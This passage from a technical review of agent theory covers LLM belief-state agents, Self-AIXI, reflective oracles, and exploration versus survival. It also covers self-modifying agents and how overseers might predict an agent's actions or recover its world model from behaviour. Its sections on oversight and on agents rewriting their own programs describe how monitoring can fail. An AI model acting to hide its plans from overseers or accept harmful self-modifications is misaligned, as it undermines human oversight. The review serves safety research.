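| Agent | Tiger: correct doors | Tiger: extra listens per game | Tiger: average return | Network: average return |
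|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) | −5.4 (−17.4 to 7.0) |
| Belief in words | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) | 7.9 (−5.2 to 21.1) |
| Calculated belief | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.1 (−4.4 to 8.2) | −2.8 (−16.0 to 10.7) |

In the tiger problem, the first two agents always opened a door after a single signal, while the agent with the calculated belief usually listened again. The model's choices did depend on the probabilities. When the researchers stopped the program from using observations, so that the belief stayed at 50%, the model kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games.

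However, the evidence for a benefit is weak. The intervals for return overlap in both tasks, and in a second run on the tiger problem, the same agent found the correct door in only 21 of 25 games (84%), about what an agent would achieve by opening a door after one signal. In the network task, the agent that described its beliefs in words had the highest average return. The computers' states never changed in that task, so it did not test whether the program could track a changing situation.

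Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to compare the new design with six other agents, but they had the budget to run only the new design and two of the others for enough games to report. They did not run ReAct, the agent that keeps a growing log, so the experiment does not show whether a belief state works better than a log.

Even when the belief is correct, the language model still chooses the action. It is instructed to maximise the expected immediate reward, which in the tiger problem means opening a door when the signals for one side lead by two, instead of waiting for a lead of three. Forty games are too few to show how much risk that adds, because two failures in 40 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 17%.

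### When a small average error hides a warning

An exact belief state retains the information from a rare warning, but that information can still be lost before the agent makes a decision. One version of Chattopadhayay and Halder's table gives probabilities to four decimal places, so a danger with a probability below 1 in 20,000 appears as 0.0000. Another version lists only the most likely states and combines the rest into one entry, so the language model isn't given the individual probability of any fatal state in that entry. The program does flag any observation that has zero probability under its model, which can alert an operator to a danger missing from the model.

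Learned summaries have a more basic problem, because training minimises an average error. For the driver who remembers only the distance, the prediction error at the hill is 0.999 on trips with the warning and 0.001 on all others, an average of 0.002. Averaged over all 100 steps of a trip, the error is 0.00002. Someone who mistakenly used this average as δ in the bound would conclude that forgetting the light loses the driver at most 0.4 out of 100.

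A summary with limited space is more likely to omit the warning light. Suppose it has room for only one fact besides the distance, either the state of the light or whether the car carries a heavy load. On half the trips the car has a heavy load, which changes the reward by 0.1 per kilometre but doesn't affect what the driver should do. Leaving out the load adds 0.25 to the total squared error in predicted rewards on an average trip, while leaving out the light adds only 0.1 if death at the hill simply earns 0. Training on reward prediction would therefore produce a summary that includes the load instead of the light.

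A penalty for death can reverse this. If the reward for death is below about −6, forgetting the light adds more error than forgetting the load. If the light comes on only once in a million trips, the reward for death has to be below about −490 for the same to hold. The required gap between success and death grows with the square root of the warning's rarity.

Another option is to train on equal numbers of safe and dangerous cases, as Lipton and colleagues did for agents that forgot their catastrophes. If half the training trips begin with the light on, dropping the light from the summary adds 25 to the squared error even without a penalty, 100 times as much as dropping the load. Both remedies need records of trips on which the driver saw the light and went down the hill anyway. If the records come from a careful driver who always stopped after a warning, they contain no crash, and the summary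 can drop the light without increasing its measured reward error.

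## Agents that predict their own actions: 2023 to 2026

The driver who planned to brake at 5 m/s² but pressed the pedal only hard enough for 4 mispredicted his own action, although his model of the car was perfect. Most planners have no model of themselves and assume they will carry out the later actions they choose now. Since 2023, theorists have studied agents that instead predict their later actions from the ones they have taken so far.

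Agents predict their own actions mainly to save computation. A planner that searches again after every observation throws away most of the work it did one step earlier. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero keep some of that work by training a network to predict the moves their search selects, then using the network to guide later searches.

### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea to its limit with Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, the ideal Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment. Self-AIXI optimises only its current action and predicts all its later ones.

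Self-AIXI keeps two mixtures. The first, ξ, is AIXI's weighted average over candidate environments. The second, ζ, is a weighted average over candidate policies, which serve as hypotheses about the agent's own behaviour:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) π(a | h)

Here ω(π | h) is the weight of policy π after history h. When the agent takes action a, it multiplies the weight of each policy by π(a | h)/ζ(a | h), so a policy gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than ζ did. For example, a driver may start by thinking it equally likely that he brakes at 90% of yellow lights or at 50%. After he brakes at ten in a row, the odds are about 357 to 1 in favour of the 90% rate.

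Let Q(h, a) be the expected discounted reward, according to ξ, of taking action a now and then behaving as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q(h, a). This action is worth at least as much as the average of the actions ζ predicted, so the agent does slightly better than predicted. The self-model ζ learns from the improved action and predicts better actions next time.

AIXI must find the best action at every point of every possible future. With four actions, two possible observations per step and a horizon of ten steps, its search tree has 8^10, or about 1.1 billion, end points. Self-AIXI needs only an average over those futures, which it can estimate by simulation. If it runs 1,000 ten-step simulations for each of the four actions, it simulates 40,000 steps. With values between 0 and 1, the standard error of each estimate is at most 0.016, however many futures there are.

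These figures are only an illustration, since Catt and colleagues describe the saving without giving numbers. An exact average would still cover every future, and no computer can run either agent exactly. Simulation can also miss rare disasters, as it does in sparse sampling. In tests of computable approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

The main theorem of Catt and colleagues states that in every environment in the class, as the history h grows,

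E[V*(h) − V(h)] → 0

V* is the highest attainable value and V is the value of Self-AIXI's policy, both under ξ. A second theorem extends this result to the rewards in the true environment, provided that ξ comes to predict correctly what AIXI's policy would lead to there.

If the theorem holds, Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but it also shares AIXI's weaknesses, such as its dependence on a good prior. Catt and colleagues deliberately avoided the stricter standard of asymptotic optimality, which AIXI does not meet, and they note that agents that meet it die.

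The proof assumes that the set of candidate policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy and that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Wyeth (2025) criticizes both assumptions in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*.

### Reflective oracles

The first assumption is a grain of truth condition applied to the agent itself. The set of policies that ζ averages over must include Self-AIXI's own policy, which looks circular because that policy depends on ζ. Wyeth pointed out that the 2023 paper gives no example of such a set.

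Self-prediction leads to a paradox for ordinary computer programs, because a program that could always predict its own actions could also do the opposite of what it predicted. For example, a program could predict whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0 and then print the digit that the prediction makes less likely, so any definite prediction would be wrong.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids the paradox. Programs can ask it whether a given program, with a given input, produces a given output with a probability above some number p. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random. When asked whether the contradictory machine prints 1 with a probability above 1/2, the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. The machine then prints 1 exactly half the time, so the random answer is allowed. Some programs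 may run forever without printing anything, and for these the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs in a consistent way.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 and proved that they exist. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, used them to fill the first gap. If the candidates are all the policies that a program can compute with one such oracle, Self-AIXI's policy is among them.

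They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can make guesses that converge on the right answers. Nobody can tell how close the current guess is, so the guesses are of little use to an agent that must keep its risk below a known limit.

Several agents can use the same oracle to predict one another, but accurate predictions do not make them safe. Suppose two drivers meet head-on and each swerves to his left or his right with equal probability. They pass each other only if both swerve left or both swerve right. Even if each driver knows the other's probabilities exactly, he cannot improve his chances by changing his own probabilities, and they collide half the time.

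### Agents inside the world they predict

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its "embedded Bayesian agents" consider hypotheses about the universe, each of which predicts the agent's actions and observations together. Observing its own actions can therefore change an agent's expectations about everything else, including other agents.

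The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent defects if it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. An embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so it cooperates.

This way of reasoning can also prevent a crash. Suppose two cars with identical software reach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends at the same moment. Each has seen other cars give way 99.9% of the time. If both treat that figure as independent of their own choice, both may drive on and collide. A car that expects the other to make the same choice will predict that driving on would end in a collision, so it will wait.

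Meulemans and colleagues give simpler universes more weight, as AIXI does with environments. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because most of the program for the first agent can be reused for the second. The agent therefore favors universes in which it has a twin, without needing to be told that it has one.

Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, the joint and separate belief distributions differ by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate beliefs can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its world.

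A self-model also helps an agent whose actions do not always follow its decisions. Wyeth gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI assumes it will carry out the actions it plans, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions from experience can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out, provided it survives the first few visits.

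Meulemans and colleagues also define k-step planners, which optimise their next k actions and predict the rest. Self-AIXI is similar to the case k = 1. With a reflective oracle, a universe that contains such a planner is among the universes the planner considers, for any k.

### Trapped by a pessimistic self-model

An agent may fail to act on the truth even when the truth is among its hypotheses. Wyeth illustrates this second gap in the Self-AIXI proof with an example called "sink or swim", which he credits to the forum user Diffractor. An agent wants to cross from one island to another. It swims well, but it is not sure that it would choose to swim once in the water.

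A numerical example shows how the agent gets stuck. It earns 0.5 per step on the first island and would earn 1 per step on the second. Crossing takes two steps without reward, one to jump in and one to swim. If the agent sinks, it earns 0 forever. The discount factor is 0.9, and earning the maximum reward forever has a value of 1. The self-model gives two hypotheses equal weight. Under both, the agent stays on the island, but if it were in the water, it would swim under one and sink under the other.

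1. Staying has a value of 0.5.
2. Jumping and then swimming has a value of 0.9², or 0.81. But the agent thinks it would swim only half the time, so it values the jump at 0.405.
3. The agent stays. Both hypotheses predicted this, so their weights do not change.
4. At the next step it makes the same comparison with the same result, and so on forever.

If the agent were in the water, it would swim, because it would value swimming at 0.9 and sinking at 0. The first hypothesis is therefore exactly right, and it has a weight of 50% from the start. The agent predicts all of its actual behaviour correctly and is wrong only about what it would do in the water, where it never goes. AIXI, which plans both steps together, would jump immediately.

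The "sensible off-policy" condition excludes this case by assumption. It limits the shortfall, which is the best attainable value minus the value the agent expects from its own predicted behaviour. On average, the shortfall after the next action that makes it largest must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the action the agent takes. At γ = 0.9, this means it must be less than about 11% larger. In the example, the shortfall is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 on the island and 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 in the water, which is 45% larger.

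Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", and Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. The islands are not very exotic, because the same problem can arise whenever the first step of a good plan is dangerous unless the agent follows it up correctly.

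Looking a few steps further ahead helps only with short crossings. A two-step planner would cross, because it chooses both the jump and the swim. Suppose instead that the crossing takes a jump and ten strokes, the discount factor is 0.99, and the self-model gives a 50% chance that the agent will sink instead of making the last stroke. A ten-step planner can choose the jump and the first nine strokes, but it has to predict the tenth. It values the crossing at half of 0.99^11, or 0.448, and stays on the island. If it were already in the water, the last stroke would be within its horizon and it would swim all the way. An 11-step planner would jump, but it would stay on the island if the crossing took one more stroke, and any fixed number of planning steps is too few for some crossing.

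Meulemans and colleagues also consider planners whose planning horizon, k, grows over time. Such a planner would eventually look far enough ahead to foresee reaching the other side of any given stretch of water, if the opportunity to cross lasted that long and the planner had enough compute for the search.

The agent loses reward by staying on the island, but it survives. The same self-doubt becomes fatal if the island is going to flood. Suppose that, in the two-step version, the flood comes after 50 more steps and the current is too strong for swimming during the last 20. The last useful moment to jump is with 22 steps left. At that point the agent still values staying at 0.451 and jumping at 0.405, so it stays and enters a dead end. An agent with an accurate self-model would have left at the start.

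Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a clearer one, that the agent gives enough weight to the hypothesis that it will keep choosing actions by its own rule. He has since marked his theorem as broken, because such an agent can still undervalue actions it never takes.

### Near-optimality through permanent exploration

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) adds permanent random exploration to Self-AIXI, which lets the agent learn the results of actions it would otherwise avoid. With probability 1 − τ, the agent takes the action with the highest Q(h, a). With probability τ, it picks uniformly at random from its A actions, so every action always has a probability of at least τ/A.

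With τ = 0.01 and four actions, the agent on the island jumps about once every 400 steps. Once in the water, it swims more than 99% of the time. It learns from a single crossing that it swims when in the water, so it would jump on purpose if it were back on the first island.

The result is that, in every environment in the class and with probability 1, the agent eventually satisfies

V*(h) − V(h) ≤ ε

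in the limit of long histories. This is strong asymptotic optimality with a tolerance ε, which depends on τ. Values here refer to the true environment. The "sensible off-policy" condition is no longer necessary, but the agent still needs a grain of truth in both mixtures. The true environment has to be among its candidate environments, and its own policy, including the random exploration, has to be among its candidate policies.

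Kim and Lee prove the full theorem for another agent, AIQI, and explain that the proof carries over to Self-AIXI with almost no changes. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without modeling the environment, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Its grain of truth condition requires that one of its candidate predictors give the true probabilities of those totals when AIQI itself chooses the later actions. Reflective oracles can meet this condition too.

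The proof for Self-AIXI has three main steps:

1. Because the truth is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions about its actual future become accurate as the history grows.
2. Every sequence of m actions has a probability of at least (τ/A)^m. A serious error about any such sequence would therefore show up in the overall prediction error, which is shrinking. The agent's values become accurate even for plans it would not normally follow.
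3. If the values are accurate, choosing the best action at each step is nearly as good as planning the whole sequence. The remaining loss comes from the exploration itself and from rewards beyond the horizon.

The second step also suggests that this may be very slow. With τ = 0.01 and four actions, a particular pair of actions may have a probability of only 1 in 160,000, and a particular sequence of ten only about 1 in 10^26. The theorem guarantees that the agent eventually becomes nearly optimal but does not limit how long this takes.

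### What exploration does to survival

The random choice does not use anything the agent has learned, including which actions are fatal. Suppose one of the four actions always kills the agent. With τ = 0.01, the agent takes that action with probability at least 0.0025 at every step, so its chance of surviving n steps is at most 0.9975^n, which falls below one half after 277 steps. This figure follows from the agent's definition and is not one of Kim and Lee's results.

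A smaller τ delays death but does not prevent it. In AIQI's theorem, τ can be at most ε(1 − γ)/10. The table applies this limit to four actions, one of which is always fatal, with γ = 0.99.

| Tolerance ε | Highest exploration rate τ | Steps until the odds of death are even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | about 5,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | about 27,700 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | about 277,000 |

With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the theorem guarantees nothing, because ε would have to be 10 and values never exceed 1.

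At an exploration rate of 0.0001, the agent is close to optimal by the usual measure. If it earns the maximum reward while alive and takes the fatal action only when exploring, the risk of death lowers its value by only about 0.25%. But its chance of surviving a million steps is about 1 in 72 billion. Kim and Lee have thus restored a version of the standard that Catt and colleagues avoided because of this danger.

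Reducing the exploration rate over time would limit the danger. If τ is 0.01/t² at step t, the chance that exploration ever picks the fatal action is at most 0.41%. The chance that it ever picks the jump has the same limit, so the agent on the island has at least a 99.59% chance of staying there forever. Random exploration cannot favour the useful untried action over the fatal one, because it does not use what the agent knows about either.

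The danger is smaller if the agent has time to correct a mistake. Suppose each action has a 0.0025 probability of being wrong by chance. If one wrong action is fatal, the agent has a 50% chance of dying within about 277 steps. If only two wrong actions in a row are fatal, it takes about 111,000 steps to reach the same risk. A single random action can be fatal only when the agent is one step from a dead end or a catastrophic state. But an agent that maximises reward, like a driver who always brakes at the last moment, may spend much of its time that close to danger.

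Learning from another policy's behaviour avoids the random actions, but Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can then fail to become even nearly optimal. It learns how much reward each action brings when the other policy chooses the actions that follow. For example, an agent that learns from the records of a racing driver who recovers from every skid will rate a fast approach to an icy bend as safe, although it may not be able to recover from a skid itself.

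### Agents that can change themselves

So far, the agent's rule for choosing actions has stayed the same. An agent that can rewrite its own program, or get someone else to do so, also has to predict how the new version will behave. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that the ability to modify itself does no harm to a perfectly rational agent that judges the consequences by its present goals, because such an agent would not turn itself into one that serves those goals less well.

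Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak showed in 2021 that this result does not extend to agents with bounded rationality. Three of the four imperfections they studied cause harm that does not grow over time. These are having slightly different goals from the ones people intended, an inaccurate model of the environment or the wrong discount factor. The fourth is not always choosing the best action, which can make an agent's performance get exponentially worse.

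Suppose, for example, that an agent has a discount factor of 0.99 and accepts any action whose value is within 0.01 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a change to its program does no harm for t steps and then lowers the value of its behaviour by x, the present value falls by 0.99^t · x. The agent may therefore accept any x up to 0.01/0.99^t. This limit is 2.7% of the maximum value for a delay of 100 steps, 7.5% for 200 and 20% for 300. If the delay is 459 steps or more, the agent may accept a change that destroys it.

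If the same agent could not modify itself, it would decide again at each step. As the disaster came closer, its discounted loss would exceed 0.01, and the agent would turn away if it still could. Self-modification removes this protection because the version that meets the disaster no longer chooses by the old rule, even if it could still turn away.

The three milder results offer only limited reassurance, because an agent with an inaccurate model may make a fatal mistake whether or not it can modify itself, and a loss that does not grow can still include a fatal mistake.

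### Reading an agent's intentions

If an agent can predict its own actions, people may be able to use those predictions to stop it before a disaster. In 2024, Stephen Chung, Scott Niekum and David Krueger compared ways of predicting the actions of agents that were small by current standards. Some of the agents planned explicitly, some had learned to plan inside their neural networks, and some did not plan.

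"Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents" compared two ways to predict what an agent will do: using the agent's internal computations, meaning its plans or network activity, and running a copy of the agent in a learned world model. Explicit plans were much more informative than network activity. They also predicted actions more reliably than simulation did when the world model was poor, probably because errors in a simulation can compound. The results for predicting events were mixed.

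This evidence suggests that an agent that replaces planning with self-prediction gives up the most useful thing for an overseer to read. Catt and colleagues see the self-model, ζ, as a substitute. They consider ζ a safety advantage because people can analyse it separately from the agent's beliefs about the world, but they add that this is no longer true if ζ is a black box.

Even a readable self-model can mislead an overseer. The agent on the island would certainly swim if it fell into the water, but its self-model assigns a 50% probability to it sinking. The self-model is accurate in situations the agent has practiced often, but the agent has usually had no practice with emergencies.

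## What competent behaviour implies about the world model: 2024 to 2026

An overseer who cannot read an agent's plans can still watch what it does. Good decisions seem to imply good predictions, and several theorems establish how far that inference holds. They start from the agent's behaviour and draw conclusions about its model, whereas the simulation lemma starts from an error in the model and bounds the harm it can do.

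### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" in 1970. The paper again uses the game from Ashby's law of requisite variety, with the state of a system in place of the disturbance. It defines a good regulator as one that minimises the entropy of the outcome.

The main step of the proof shows that the best regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Suppose a regulator sometimes brings about outcome A and sometimes outcome B in some state, and that overall A occurs 60% of the time and B 40%. The entropy is then 0.97 bits. If the regulator brings about A more often in that state, so that the overall shares become 70% and 30%, the entropy falls to 0.88 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy in this way. If the best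 regulator is also as simple as possible, it gives exactly one response in each state. Conant and Ashby called this rule a model of the system.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that this proves only that the regulator is deterministic. The regulator may even respond the same way in every state. If the rower above the waterfall always rows towards the near bank, that single instruction would count as his "model" of the river.

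Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which includes what causes what as well as what follows what. For example, suppose a car's warning light comes on whenever the brake fluid runs low. A table of transition probabilities can predict both without showing which controls the other. A driver who only receives new destinations doesn't need to know. But if a mechanic removes the bulb, the driver has to know that an unlit warning light no longer means the brakes are fine. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

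### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

The 2025 theorem concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. A goal is a sequence of subgoals that the agent has to achieve in order, or a list of such sequences, any one of which will do. Two numbers describe how competent the agent is:

- The goal depth, n, is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle.
- The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent falls short of the best policy. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance.

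If the best policy achieves a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 10% must achieve it at least 45% of the time. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the state and acts deterministically, that the environment is finite and its probabilities never change, and that the agent can reach every state from every other.

Suppose an overseer wants to know how often a car skids on a certain bend, and the true rate is 10%. He asks the driver to take the bend 100 times and to choose one of two goals: sound his horn first and then skid at most k times, or flash his lights first and then skid more than k times. The driver cannot influence how often the car skids, so he should pick the likelier goal. At k = 9 that is "more than 9", with a probability of 55%, and at k = 10 it is "at most 10", with a probability of 58%. A perfect driver therefore switches goals at k = 10,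 and the overseer can divide 10 by 100 to get the skid rate.

The overseer needs only the driver's first action, so nobody has to drive round the bend. The overseer can find the switch with about seven questions by halving the range each time. An imperfect driver switches in nearly the same place. A driver with a 50% failure rate can switch only at 9, 10 or 11.

These goals have a depth of 201, made up of one signal, 100 arrivals at the bend and 100 outcomes. In general, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

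√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the bend, with a failure rate of 10%, the bound is 0.032. Reducing it to a tenth of that requires goals 100 times as deep. An agent with a failure rate of 90% still reveals the probability, but it needs goals nine times as deep as the 10% agent does for the same bound. Richens and colleagues infer that no agent can become good at a wide range of long tasks without learning a model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it one.

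### Agents that look one step ahead

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state can perform perfectly even though its behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

In an environment where all actions have the same effect, every action is equally good for every one-step goal, so any behaviour is perfect. An observer can never rule out that the agent is in such an environment, where any given transition could have any probability from 0 to 1.

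This matters for catastrophes that an agent can avoid by looking one step ahead, such as entering the forbidden zone in Pong. An agent could avoid every such catastrophe for as long as it runs, and we still could not conclude from its record that it can predict anything, because a rule as simple as the rower's can produce safe behaviour.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. Their agents took random actions for 500 to 10,000 steps, learned a model from the results and planned with it. The recovery procedure, a simplified version of the one in the proof, used only the agents' choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities over 10 agents in each case.

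| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every training length, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 100% and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked, apparently because the agents' average failure rate was low.

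Increasing goal depth beyond about 100 barely reduced the error. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own models. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, so its estimate of a probability of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.04.

These agents planned with an explicit model, so the experiment tests whether an observer can recover a model from behaviour, not whether an agent trained without a model acquires one. With an average error of 0.031, the recovered model is also far too inaccurate to reveal a rare danger.

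### Randomised agents and hidden states

Santiago Cifuentes of the research group Dovetail removed two of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, first allows the agent to choose at random. The failure rate must then be below 50%, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals always has at least half the best chance of success, and its choices carry no information. With N attempts at the transition, and so a depth of 2N + 1, the error is at most

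√[2P(1 − P)L/N] + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)]

For the bend, with 100 attempts and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is 0.054 instead of 0.032.

The same bound holds if the agent cannot see the state, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals still refer to the hidden states and have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually take the bend 100 times without noticing. The only decision that matters is therefore the first one, which goal to pursue. To choose correctly, the agent needs the correct skid rate, whatever its source.

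Cifuentes acknowledges that this is a strange kind of competence. If the goals referred to observations instead of hidden states, an agent that observed the same thing in every state could perform perfectly without knowing anything about those states. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

He also shows that much simpler goals can be enough. Suppose the driver can aim for either one skid on the next pass or s passes in a row without a skid. At a skid rate of 10%, one skid is less likely than 21 clean passes but more likely than 22. If a perfect driver chooses the clean passes when s is 21 and the skid when s is 22, the skid rate must be between 9.9% and 10.3%. This test uses goals of depth 45 instead of 201. For agents that choose without randomness, the error from such goals shrinks roughly like (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

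### Low average regret and the need for memory

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops the requirement that the agent do well on every goal and assumes only that it does well on average over the goals in a test. He calls his results selection theorems because they show which internal structure a set of tasks selects for.

The argument rests on simple bets. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the agent wins if it bets correctly on whether it will happen. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its chance of winning is 0.8 − 0.6w. Its regret, defined here as the shortfall from the best possible chance (0.8) as a fraction of that chance, is 0.75w. An agent with a regret of 3% therefore makes the worse bet 4% of the time. The closer the event's probability is to 50%, the less a given regret limits how often the agent makes the worse bet.

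In a visible environment, Nayebi applies this to the same pairs of goals as Richens and colleagues. One version of his bound on the average error is

1.73/√N + 1.5 × average regret

plus a term that shrinks like 1/N. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 1%, this is about 0.032. More attempts reduce only the first term. The constants depend on a margin that one can choose freely, but no choice brings the second term below the average regret itself.

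When states are hidden, Nayebi has the agent bet on what it will observe after a fixed series of actions, which the environment then carries out. His memory theorem concerns two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. An agent whose memory does not distinguish them must bet the same way after both, so it is wrong after at least one.

The driver who may or may not have seen the brake warning light before he reached the hill is such a case. Suppose he is tested with bets on whether he would survive the descent, using histories drawn from ordinary trips, 1 in 1,000 of which began with a warning. By the theorem, a driver who forgets the light has an average regret of at least 0.05%, so a driver with a lower regret must remember it. If half the trips in the test began with a warning, any regret below 12.5% would show that he remembers it. A test can therefore show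 that an agent remembers rare warnings only if the test includes enough of them or the agent's regret is close to zero.

An agent can remember the right distinctions without knowing the probabilities. It should make the same bet on an event whether the chance is 60% or 90%, and Nayebi proves that even perfect bets do not in general reveal the probability. An evaluator can estimate it by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²).

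The table compares the assumptions of the three papers.

| | Richens and colleagues | Cifuentes | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | no | yes | yes |
| Competence | on every goal in a set | on every goal in a set | on average |
| Hidden states | no | yes, but goals refer to them | yes, with bets on observations |
| States the agent cannot leave | no | no | only in the results for hidden states |

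### The depth that reveals a danger of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a bridge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing at each crossing. To satisfy the 2025 theorem, someone also has to rebuild the bridge and revive the driver after every collapse. For a perfect agent, the bound falls to 1 in 10,000 when

n − 1 = 2(1 − P)/P = 19,998

so the agent has to master goals of depth 19,999, which involve 9,999 crossings. Even then the guarantee is weak, because someone who simply guesses that the bridge never collapses is also wrong by only 1 in 10,000. Bringing the error down to a tenth of the true probability takes a depth of about two million.

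The depth has to be so large because, on these goals, a perfect driver and a driver who believes that the bridge cannot collapse make the same choices below a depth of about 13,900. For up to 6,931 crossings, having no collapse is more likely than having one or more, so both drivers always choose "at most k", even at k = 0. Cifuentes's simpler goals do no better here, because a single collapse is as likely as about 92,100 safe crossings in a row.

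Other goals can reveal the danger at a smaller depth. If the environment contains a fair coin, the overseer can ask the driver to choose between a collapse at the next crossing and a run of heads. A collapse is less likely than 13 heads in a row but more likely than 14, so a perfect driver's choices place its probability between 1 in 16,384 and 1 in 8,192, at a depth of only 29. The formula's depth of 19,999 applies to any permitted environment, but some environments need far less.

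But this shortcut depends on an unusual skill: the driver must choose the slightly more achievable of two goals that both fail more than 99.9% of the time, whatever he does. This counts as competence under the theorem's definition, which measures failure relative to the best achievable chance of success. Watching a driver do his job wouldn't show whether he has this skill.

### Competence on everyday goals

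A driver can be wrong about the bridge and still do well on everyday goals. Suppose he has to cross the river 100 times and can also take a ferry that never sinks. If he believes the bridge is perfectly safe and always uses it, he completes the job 99% of the time, compared with 100% if he always takes the ferry. His failure rate is therefore within 1%, and it stays within 10% on jobs of up to 1,053 crossings, but over 50,000 crossings the bridge has a 99.3% chance of collapsing.

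Richens and colleagues note that for any agent that is imperfect or has a limited goal depth, there can be transitions so unlikely that the agent does not have to learn them. They present this as a natural way to be efficient, and for ordinary tasks it is. But it also means that an agent can have a good record on common goals while knowing nothing about an unlikely transition that leads to catastrophe.

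We can't infer much from the driver taking the ferry either. He may know the exact risk, wildly overestimate it, or prefer ferries regardless of the risk. He is safe in each case, so even perfect avoidance of a catastrophe does not imply an accurate estimate of its probability.

Rare dangers are even harder to detect when regret is averaged. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and a completely wrong estimate of one of them adds at most 0.0005 to the average error. Nayebi's lotteries measure probabilities directly, but his bound guarantees a typical error of 1 in 10,000 only if the tester uses more than 5,000 lotteries and the agent's average regret is below 1 in 200 million. Lotteries concentrated near zero would be more efficient, but his theorem does not cover them.

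If a collapse is fatal, the 2025 theorem and its extension by Cifuentes do not apply, since both require a way back from every state. A dead driver cannot cross again, so goals with two or more collapses are impossible. The overseer could still offer a choice between N safe crossings and a collapse within N crossings, and a driver who knew the true risk would switch to the collapse at N = 6,932. For this to work, he would have to be competent at dying, which is difficult to train and which a designer would not want. Nayebi's results for hidden states avoid this problem because they allow inescapable states and require the agent only to predict the outcome of a fatal action.

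Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death could have driven the evolution of world models, because an animal has to succeed at its first attempt when failure would kill it. This is plausible for dangers the animal meets often, but their theorem cannot establish it because the theorem excludes death.

### Information in behaviour and models in use

Even where these theorems apply, they show only that an observer can work out the probabilities from the agent's choices, and the agent may not use them to plan. Suppose an engineer measures the skid rate on the bend and writes down the right choice for every k, and the driver follows the list. An overseer who questions the driver will recover the 10% rate, but the driver may never have thought about skidding, and the list will not help him decide how fast to take the bend in the rain. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they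 prove a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it.

An agent can also know more than its behaviour shows. If it has a good world model but plans badly, it will fail at many goals, and an overseer may recover little of that model from its behaviour. Researchers might still find the model by examining the inside of the agent's network.

Nayebi shows that the recovered probabilities describe what would follow from an action, such as how often a car skids if the driver brakes. They do not in general determine whether a particular car that skidded would have stayed on the road if its driver had not braked.

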